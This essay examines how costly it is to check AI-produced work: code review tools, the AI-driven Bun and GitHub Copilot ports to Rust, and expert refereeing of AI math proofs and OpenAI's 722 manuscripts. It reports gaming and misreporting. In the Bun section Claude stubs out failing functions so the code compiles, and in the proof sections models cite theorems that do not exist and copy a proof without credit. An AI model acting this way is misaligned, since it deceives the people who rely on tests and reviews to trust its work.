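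Anthropic says its own AI review tool raised the share of its pull requests that get a substantive review from 16 to 54 percent. Before that, about five in six got no substantive review. For most of those, the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer was almost no review, so even a mediocre one would be an improvement. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the tool's findings as incorrect, but this counts only false alarms, not the errors the tool missed.

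Missed errors are harder to count. Osmani describes a test in which an engineer ran four AI review tools on the same 146 pull requests. Together they flagged 617 places in the code. Of these, 93.4 percent were flagged by only one tool, and none were flagged by all four. On average, each tool flagged about 27 percent of the 617.

If most of these flags were right, each tool missed most of what the others found, and all four together probably missed many more errors. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. If two catches from a pond have few fish in common, most of the pond's fish were in neither catch. The argument is weaker here because the tools partly looked for different kinds of errors.

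Benchmarks of AI code review tools conflict on which one catches the most bugs. In one, Greptile caught 82 percent and CodeRabbit 44 percent. In another, CodeRabbit caught a larger share than any other tool, though only about half of what it reported was correct. Osmani advises running two different reviewers on important code and measuring them on one's own projects.

Osmani also recommends matching the review to the possible damage. A change to a settings file might need only an automatic check and a quick look, while payment code should get thorough tests and reviews by two AIs and a person who knows that system. In the economic model, this means checking more when D is large. This approach saves expert time without relying on AI reviewers to catch everything, but somebody first has to recognize which changes are dangerous.

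SRLabs, which companies pay to audit the security of their code, uses AI only late in an audit. Its experts first read the code themselves, then use a model to look for things they may have missed. They find that the model gives useful leads but that an expert must still check almost all of them. If they ran the model first, they would spend their time sorting its findings before they understood the system.

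### How much still needs a person

AI companies have the best tools and the strongest reasons to use them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at one such company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

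If the effort of checking put a hard limit on AI-assisted work, that limit should have been visible there. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which take little effort to check.

Google DeepMind said that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure doesn't measure review, because a person can steer an agent without reading the code, or carefully review a change that the agent made alone. Some of these changes may have needed a person because the model could not do the job, and faster checking would not have changed that.

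Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. An employer who delegated such a task would have to pay someone to decide whether the result was acceptable and to find and fix its shortcomings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to judge it would not have solved the problem.

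## Two large programs rewritten by AI agents

In 2026 two teams each accepted more than 750,000 lines of AI-written code within four months, although nobody had read all of it. Each was porting a program, which means rewriting it in another programming language without changing its behavior.

Programmers used to advise strongly against rewriting large programs from scratch. In 2000, Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to do so the worst strategic mistake a software company can make (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such projects overran. A team would expect to need nine months, but the rewrite could take more than two years because other programmers kept adding features to the old program, which the new one then needed too.

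### How Sumner checked the Bun port

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has more than 22 million monthly downloads. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it from Zig to Rust. In Zig, programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

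Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the port, so he had reason to present the result favorably. But Anthropic's Claude Code runs on Bun, so a bad port could also have seriously harmed the company.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each common Zig pattern. Claude recorded the rules in a guide and made a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

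For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Claude removed some of them by replacing the faulty functions with ones that compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

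Bun's tests came next. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version exactly as they had on the Zig version. Sumner lists them first when he explains how he became confident enough to merge so much AI-written code. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results.

Two AI reviewers had examined every line of the port before it first ran on the project's test servers, but 972 test files failed, nearly a quarter of the total. A single fault can make many tests fail, so this is not a count of bugs, but AI review alone would have let a broken program through. Two days later only 23 files were failing. Sumner merged the port on May 14, 11 days after starting, when every test passed on all six supported platforms. He had confirmed that the tests were really running and that the agents had not deleted or skipped any,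 since Claude could otherwise have achieved a perfect score by weakening the tests.

Sumner also compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side. He couldn't have compared all of it, since reading the million added lines at 500 lines an hour would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. He spent most of his effort monitoring the agents and checking that the AI reviewers caught discrepancies. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

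After merging the port, Bun offered it only as an early version that people could choose to install. Claude Code switched to it on June 17. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's account. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" the switch. That is good evidence that the port works for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but weaker evidence for the rest. The switch also meant that many Claude Code users were helping to test the port, probably without knowing it.

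The AI work before the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. This covers the reviewers and repairs as well as the first translation, so it includes much of the verification cost. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the port by hand. He would never have assigned them to it, so the realistic alternative was to keep the Zig version and keep fixing its bugs.

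### What the checks missed

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the port) and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. In Bun's Zig code, the code inside an assertion always ran. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the released program, along with everything inside it. The assertion contained a call that tracked files for refreshing web pages during development, so refreshing broke in some projects. Refreshing still worked in the debugging version.

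Someone comparing the two programs side by side would have seen nearly the same line in both. More time might not have helped a reader who didn't know about this difference between the languages.

Another error was much easier to see. Claude had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that the number was temporary. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit. A programmer who read the comment could have caught the mistake, but reading a million new lines would have taken a lot of time. The tests didn't catch it either, presumably because none of them used enough file names.

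The damage from a third error was tiny: in one menu, the name of the package "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

There may be more regressions that nobody has found. After the merge, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and began running Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on automatically generated input around the clock. The first 100 billion runs led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, although some of those fixes were made after the port.

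### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks why the tests should be good enough for a million lines of Rust that no person had reviewed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) points out that the tests had missed all the bugs Sumner complained about in the Zig version. His question is fair, though he is not a neutral observer, since Bun was a famous user of Zig and relations between the projects had broken down.

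Part of the answer is that the port was easier to test. The tests only had to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version, and a bug in both left users no worse off. The Rust compiler also checks for memory errors throughout the code, including code that no test runs. It can't fully check sections marked "unsafe", but these make up only about 4 percent of Bun's Rust code.

Kelley is still right that passing the tests doesn't show that the port is correct. The tests can miss new bugs just as they missed the old ones, and at least 19 new bugs got past the checks. Copied bugs aren't always harmless either. The smaller storage block made it possible to trigger a counting error carried over from Zig.

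Kelley also doubts that all the improvements came from switching to Rust. Sumner attributes a speed gain of 2 to 5 percent to an optimization across languages, which Kelley says Zig already supported. Kelley also says that much of the reduction in Bun's size came from separate work that the team could have done in Zig. If so, the port was less valuable than it seems, even if it was accurate.

### How GitHub moved the Copilot runtime

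GitHub's port was slower and more gradual. The Copilot runtime is the software that manages GitHub's AI agents, including their sessions and calls to models and tools. It was written in TypeScript, and GitHub wanted a Rust version that could run inside other programs. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) presents the rewrite as unaffordable before agents.

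Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led the work. It took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to Engineer's Codex, Toub estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that he spent roughly three weeks on the work himself, and he thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

The team replaced one component at a time, so if something broke after a change, they had a good idea where to look. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that the team used N-API, an interface through which JavaScript programs can call compiled code, so the new Rust components could work with the remaining TypeScript. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the work, which went through 128 pull requests.

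GitHub shipped 135 releases during the port, so users tried the new code in stages. Running the Rust runtime inside another program gave the largest speed gains, 6 to 21 times in GitHub's benchmarks. In early October users still had to turn this option on themselves, which limited how many a fault could affect.

GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents." Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. He also says no human read all 800,000 lines. Toub could hardly have done so in three weeks of work, because he would have had to read more than 6,600 lines an hour for about 120 hours. The $120,000 understates the cost of checking because it doesn't include the time of Toub's teammates.

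Agents had added code much more slowly to the .NET runtime, another program that Microsoft maintains. Microsoft reports that in ten months its programmers merged 535 of 878 pull requests from Copilot's coding agent, which added about 95,000 lines. Ordinary fixes need less code than a port, so the totals don't measure productivity. But each fix also requires someone to decide what the program should do, which was mostly settled in advance for the Copilot port.

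### Why a port is easier to check

To check a program, someone has to decide what it should do and then find out whether it does. In a port, the old program already defines most of what the new one should do. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls a codebase "the most faithful spec of the product", because it is what users and engineers deal with every day.

Existing tests then make it easy to check whether the new program does the same thing. If each of Bun's 60,624 tests had taken ten minutes to write, together they would have taken about 10,000 hours, more than the roughly 6,000 hours that three engineers would have spent on the port in a year. But the project already had the tests from normal development, and reusing them took mainly computer time. A team with the same amount of code and no tests could get the same translation from a model, but would have to do much more work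 to verify it.

Where there are no tests, programmers can also check a rewrite by giving the old and new versions the same input and comparing the results. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to port about 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in two weeks. The developer required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and reported no regressions. Nobody had to work out the right answer for each input, so any JavaScript program could serve as a test.

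This works only for inputs that someone tries, and only where the results should match. For example, Sumner wanted Bun to use less memory than before, so he could not treat every difference from the Zig version as an error.

Fast generation also makes the comparison easier. In the old kind of rewrite, the reference program kept changing for a year or more. Bun's Zig code could change for only 11 days, and GitHub replaced each component directly in the code that everyone was working on.

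### Work without a reliable reference

A new product has no old version to compare it with. Teams often can't write all the tests beforehand either, because they settle some questions by trial and error. Engineer's Codex gives the examples of how an interface should feel and whether a particular function needs to exist.

A bug fix is somewhere in between. The old program is wrong in the case being fixed, so a person has to decide what the right answer is, but it is still a good reference for everything the fix should leave alone. Making a program faster is more like a port, because the results should stay the same.

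Some old systems are also poor references for checking a rewrite. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss undocumented behavior that users may rely on. Microsoft advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing its C and C++ with Rust. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize programs of several million lines in months. He worries that board members in government and finance will believe it.

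Sumner worked at about the speed in the advertisement. But Bun was five years old, had tens of thousands of tests, and had its original author to supervise the port. A bank might have a decades-old system with few tests and no employee who remembers why it treats certain accounts differently. Running the old and new versions side by side for a month would not test a rule that applies only at the end of the year.

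### Whether people can maintain the new code

Tests of a program's behavior don't measure how easily people can understand and change its code. Sumner tried to keep the code maintainable by staying close to the original Zig, even where Rust programmers would normally write it differently. He argues that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new code. That is plausible for the existing team, but a newcomer who knows only Rust may find the code strange.

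The team plans to gradually rewrite the code in a more typical Rust style. The tests will remain useful, but as the code changes, the Zig version will become a less useful guide to how each part works, so reviewers will have to judge more of the changes without a matching original.

Kelley asks how long Bun takes to build now that it is in Rust, which the tests also would not show. The Zig compiler, a program of about 600,000 lines, builds from scratch in 16 seconds. Sumner's post gives no figure for Bun. If builds are much slower, every later change will take longer to try out, even if the port was accurate.

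Better evidence would be how long the team takes to fix bugs over the next year or two, and how often its fixes break something else. Sumner wrote his account less than two months after the merge, which was too early to measure either.

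## Experts who checked individual AI proofs by hand

Bun's developers could check new code against the old program, but mathematicians have no earlier version to check a new proof against. In 2026 experts gave two sets of AI proofs far more attention than most papers by people get: the answers to a test called First Proof, and OpenAI's disproof of a famous conjecture in geometry.

### A test that nobody graded

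In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The questions were lemmas that the team had proved in five pages or less but had not published. The team kept the proofs encrypted for about a week. During that time anyone could try the questions on an AI system, and no model could have found the answers online.

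The best public models had solved two of the ten problems in the team's own trials. OpenAI's internal model then appeared to solve five, and Google DeepMind's system Aletheia six. According to Scientific American, AI systems together solved as many as eight, at least partially. Moskowitz puts the total at "at least six" in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*.

The total is uncertain because the team had no money for graders and left the judging to an informal online discussion. By the time the team released its own proofs, experts were already questioning some answers that had looked credible, and they never fully agreed about one of DeepMind's six answers. It was also unclear how much the models had done alone. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's statement that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that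 had looked fruitful, although the rules did not allow this.

### Why the errors are hard to find

The organizers learned that some answers were nearly impossible to vet. Mohammed Abouzaid's remark that no informed human would make such mistakes came from this first round. Such mistakes can be hard to spot because a referee reads selectively, expecting a trained author to get the routine parts right and to take care over the hard ones. A referee in a hurry would skim citations and routine calculations. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

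Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that a trained person would almost never make as many basic errors as a model does and also come up with subtle, original and correct ideas. If a student's proof contains a basic error, a teacher can reasonably guess that the rest is poor too. Someone who makes the same guess about a model's proof might throw away a good idea.

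Correct answers can also take work to check. Tamara Kolda, who contributed one of the ten questions, found that two public models had solved it with a technique she hadn't used, and neither named a source. Only the similarity of the two answers made her suspect that the technique was already known, and she had to track down the original herself.

### Thirty referees in two days

For the second round, the organizers planned to hire anonymous reviewers with grants and donations from AI companies. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the round in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. University teams built the other three, which call public models repeatedly and have them check and improve the answers.

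The problems' authors suggested referees, and the organizers needed several rounds of invitations to recruit three for each problem. The thirty referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. They graded 39 answers instead of 40 because one system had a technical failure on one problem. Two or three referees graded each answer, which they knew only by an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger.

An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When an answer contained a mathematical error or gap, the organizers asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the fix. If not, the revisions counted as major and the answer failed.

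| System | Answers passed | Cost of generating the answers |
|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Princeton | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

In all, the referees passed 17 answers, found that three needed major revisions and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the number of problems at six or seven, because some answers were on the border between grades. The models tested were public ones from May 2026, and current models would probably do better.

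Thirty people working for two days is 60 expert-days, or about a day and a half for each answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers cost about $12 each to generate. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, checking each answer cost about 100 times as much as generating it.

Having models check each other's work helped somewhat. The Zurich system was built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and did at least as well as that model on every problem it answered, but at 27 times the total cost. The UCLA system cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but passed no more often. All three university systems still sent referees wrong proofs.

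The organizers gave each referee "modest research funding" of an unstated amount. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI answer is "kind of a painful, thankless task". According to the magazine, reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, though most of that is presumably waiting, since referees have other work. These referees had funding, a fixed date and colleagues in the room, and they finished in two days, which suggests that much of the usual delay comes from cost and incentives. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the money, the meeting and the appeal of a prominent project.

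In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert recalls that the people who wrote the problems discussed whether they should be paid, since mathematicians usually do such work "for free" while AI companies find it extremely valuable.

### What the referees found

The answers tended to work through routine steps in great detail and rush past the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

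ChatGPT made a subtler mistake on a problem about random processes. It cited a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, and closing that gap was the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. A mathematician from another field might not have found it even in a month.

A false citation can take a long time to resolve even after someone notices it. The Zurich system's answer to another problem relied on a claim that it attributed to the literature. One of the two papers it cited proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof before the answer was rejected. Other systems labeled their answers incomplete, which saved the referees this work.

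Some correct proofs were also slow to read. One referee called an answer essentially flawless, but so technical and poorly motivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Moskowitz reports that some correct answers took a mathematician hours to decipher.

An answer could pass even if a journal would probably have rejected it. Three systems solved a problem from Richard Schwartz of Brown University by adapting his published proof of a similar theorem, and none gave him proper credit. One copied parts of the proof almost line by line, including the labels. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected that answer at once if a person had submitted it, but the organizers had told them not to fail mathematically correct answers over citations.

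The referees reached a verdict on every answer, so inability to check was not an absolute barrier for these proofs. But the conditions were favorable, because every answer had to fit in twelve pages and every problem already had a human proof that another expert had checked. Princeton's system twice tried to prove the opposite of the correct result, a mistake that is much easier to spot when the answer is already known. The organizers also didn't plant errors to test the referees, so nobody knows how many errors the referees missed.

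### A counterexample that nobody could draw

In 1946 Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitable square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The problem was still unsolved in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

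*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The new construction replaces them with a sequence of larger number systems whose dimension grows without limit. Each system contains many numbers of length 1. Adding one of these to a point in the arrangement gives a point exactly one unit away, which is usually also in the arrangement.

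The arrangement then has at most B^f points and at least A^f/2 unit distances, where A and B stay fixed as f grows. If A is larger than B, the number of unit distances among n points grows at least as fast as n^(log A/log B), where the exponent is above 1. The hard part is finding an infinite sequence of number systems in which A stays larger than B. The proof does this using work by Golod and Shafarevich in algebraic number theory.

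In this version, ε is about 6 × 10^(−38), so n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits for n^ε to reach 2. Nobody could test the claim by drawing the points and counting, so someone had to check the reasoning.

### From OpenAI to nine mathematicians

The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people at OpenAI then improved the writing with Codex, the company's programming agent. According to Computational Complexity's *OpenAI Produces a Counterexample to the Erdos Conjecture* (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result.

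OpenAI had good reason to be careful. In October 2025 its representatives had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, and other experts pointed out that people had already solved them, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. A second false claim would have been very embarrassing, so the company's borne share, in the economic model's terms, was high.

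Sellke and Sawhney asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. He writes that he was soon convinced. Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom and Litt, eventually wrote the companion paper. They found the original argument valid, though it lacked references to closely related earlier work.

The mathematicians also made the proof easier to check. The model's proof controlled many prime numbers at once, but Will Sawin noticed after reading it that controlling one was enough. Their version takes only a few pages. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks this brevity is why the checking went fairly smoothly. If the argument had been somewhat longer, he writes, people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. Extra length might therefore have deterred even leading mathematicians from checking a historic result.

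The nine authors did not all check the proof independently. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail, and he comments instead on what it shows about AI.

The problem belongs to combinatorial geometry, but the proof came from number theory, so number theorists were best able to check it. Noga Alon believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, while two of the number theorists among the nine, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had never heard of it before. A journal editor who looked for referees among people who had published on unit distances could easily have chosen the wrong ones. This may happen more often with AI proofs, since the models draw on every field and few people know even two fields well.

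### Would an obscure proof get the same attention?

The problem's fame made it much easier to find people to check the proof, and anyone who found a mistake would have become well known for it. Erdős had offered $500 for a solution, and Bloom had put the problem on a top-ten list a month before the announcement. Gowers says he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. The day after the announcement, someone asked on MathOverflow, a site for research questions, how large the exponent could be. By June people were publishing improved values, according to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that two groups had also translated the proof into Lean, a proof assistant, assuming two older theorems without proof.

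Wood believes that a similar group of experts could have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring them together until OpenAI claimed to have a proof. She also warns that the success gives no information about all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She writes that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

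First Proof got experts to check obscure lemmas, but only ten at a time, with funding and a lot of publicity. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, is a more ordinary case. He used ChatGPT on an open question about an optimization method from 1983, and told Quanta Magazine that he knew ten people who would very much appreciate an answer. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, so Ryu checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back. After about 12 hours over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version. The full result took a few more days.

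An obscure result is most likely to get a careful check when the person using the model is qualified to check it and will have their name on the paper, as Ryu was and did. When that person is not an expert, someone else has to spend a day or more checking a result that perhaps ten people want and that has a good chance of being wrong. At First Proof's rate, checking the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take about 1,100 expert-days.

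## OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. The manuscripts are in a public GitHub repository, with rules for revising and citing them. OpenAI had begun training the model on August 28. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by September 21 the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*.

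### What the manuscripts contain

The 722 manuscripts cover fewer than 722 problems. OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups of related results, and one group may hold several proofs or consequences of the same idea. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore published something on about 9 percent of them.

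*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63 percent of the 372 problems fully solved and says it has solved special cases of another 27 percent. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a reader can sometimes check by working through a single case. Most of the others are proofs of general statements, which someone has to follow from beginning to end.

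Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 manuscripts, about 42 percent, in Lean, which checks proofs by computer. This check guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other manuscripts, more than 400, had no complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warns that they may contain errors.

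How much checking a manuscript needs has little to do with how important it is. The most celebrated one is 199 pages long and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8, where earlier mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). But the proof is in Lean, and its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines instead of the 199 pages.

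A manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is shorter but harder to settle. This version of the problem asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The paper runs to 62 pages and relies on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. A referee who checked all 62 pages and found no mistake therefore still could not certify the theorem. If each of the three papers independently had a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that the theorem has a complete proof would be about 73 percent.

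Most of the 4,000 attempts failed, which is another reason for caution about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. The high failure rate exposes OpenAI's screening to the contamination trap that Avestimehr and colleagues describe. If the model had produced a plausible wrong proof for every problem it failed to solve, and the screening had let through 2 percent of those proofs, about 74 of the 372 groups would be wrong. The real number is probably lower, because Lean screened many of the results and a model can also report failure. But OpenAI's screening would have to be very good to justify trusting a manuscript without a Lean proof.

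### One wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error. Under the first paper's own convention, a certain quantity should have been −1, but the model used +1. With the correct sign, a count that the proof needed to be zero is not zero, so the theorem used in the next step does not apply and the proof fails. Two other manuscripts used the same construction and failed too, including one on a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

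A wrong sign is easy to confirm but also easy to skim past. A complete Lean proof could not have contained it.

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent of the release. That figure counts only flaws found within a day, and a revision may fix something minor, so it is not an error rate. Leech and colleagues call repairs normal in research at this level. The figure does show that a mistake can spread when one model writes hundreds of papers and reuses its own methods, whereas a human author who gets a sign wrong usually spoils one paper.

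EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the repository listed 719 manuscripts by October 16, still in 372 groups. 凤凰网's account from November 10 mentions no further withdrawals. That would be reassuring only if many people had read the remaining manuscripts closely by then, since a flawed manuscript that nobody reads also stays in the repository.

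### The people who started reading

Some mathematicians started work on the manuscripts at once. By October 8 the number theorist Frank Calegari had posted a digest of some of the results. He called the zeta-function theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had expected without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Someone outside OpenAI reran the Lean check. On October 10, Leech and colleagues pointed to a new paper that already built on the theorem.

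Nobody had to pay these readers, because the theorem was important enough that mathematicians wanted to know how the proof worked, and anyone who extended it could publish the extension. It was also one of the results that least needed a person to check its steps. Mathematicians read proofs of famous theorems out of curiosity, as they did for the unit distance problem, but there is no reason to expect them to do the same for the several hundred manuscripts that are not famous and have no Lean proof.

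According to Signal Desk, The Verge collected reactions from more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words like "overwhelming" and "surreal". Its headline predicted that they would need years to make sense of the release. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, says proofs are going from scarce to abundant, and doubts that people's ability to verify and understand them will keep pace.

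### The people who objected

In a statement of October 7, which Tao published as a guest post on his blog, the Association for Human Mathematics described the release of more than 700 files at once as a display of power and called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) quotes the association's complaint that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done".

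Part of the complaint is that OpenAI gets the publicity for a solved problem as soon as it posts the manuscript, while the person who spends a week confirming the proof gets little. The people checking these proofs are in a similar position to curl's maintainers, except that OpenAI puts its own name on the work and loses credibility when a proof fails. The company took down the three bad manuscripts within a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT credited OpenAI for the quick correction but said it would need to do more to win back trust.

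Paying the checkers would address that complaint, but not the association's objection to a company deciding on its own which problems to solve and when to release hundreds of answers. A mathematician who shares that objection might refuse the work no matter how much it paid.

Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have released the manuscripts with Lean proofs first and posted the rest separately with a request for help in checking them. The company already knew which manuscripts had Lean proofs, so separating them would have taken almost no extra work. At First Proof's rate, reading only the manuscripts without a Lean proof would take about 640 expert-days instead of 1,100. People would still have to compare the formal statements with the original problems, but that takes much less work than reading the proofs.

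Mathematicians also objected that they could not use the model themselves. A referee who gets stuck on a human paper can write to the author, but readers of these manuscripts could not question the model, and OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is working to release the model responsibly and promises better citations and clearer exposition in future papers. Better writing and citations would make checking faster and required no new mathematics, so at least some of the work of checking came from how OpenAI chose to publish.

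### Solomon and the Navier–Stokes proof

Justin Solomon, a computer scientist and associate dean at MIT, said on the podcast *Odd Lots* that he had tried to read OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company announced before the October release, but could not get past the opening pages. This report relies only on a secondhand account from 凤凰网, which reports in one place that he read the first few pages and could not go on, and in another that he did not get through even those.

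Of all the reactions, Solomon's sounds most like an inability to check, since paying him more for the same afternoon would presumably not have helped. But his research is in geometry and computer graphics, and most mathematicians would also fail to read a long new proof outside their own field. His difficulty shows that a talented, technically trained reader can be unable to check such a proof, but specialists in fluid equations may still be able to.

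We also can't easily separate his ability from his time. With a year to study the background he might well manage the proof, in which case the obstacle is how long checking takes. If the proof is badly written, a better exposition would help him more than extra time or ability. It would point to real inability if a group of specialists with time, money and a reason to finish still could not reach a verdict, or approved a proof that later turned out to be wrong. The wrong sign is weak evidence of this kind, because it got past whatever screening OpenAI did, but there is no record of how carefully anyone had read that page.

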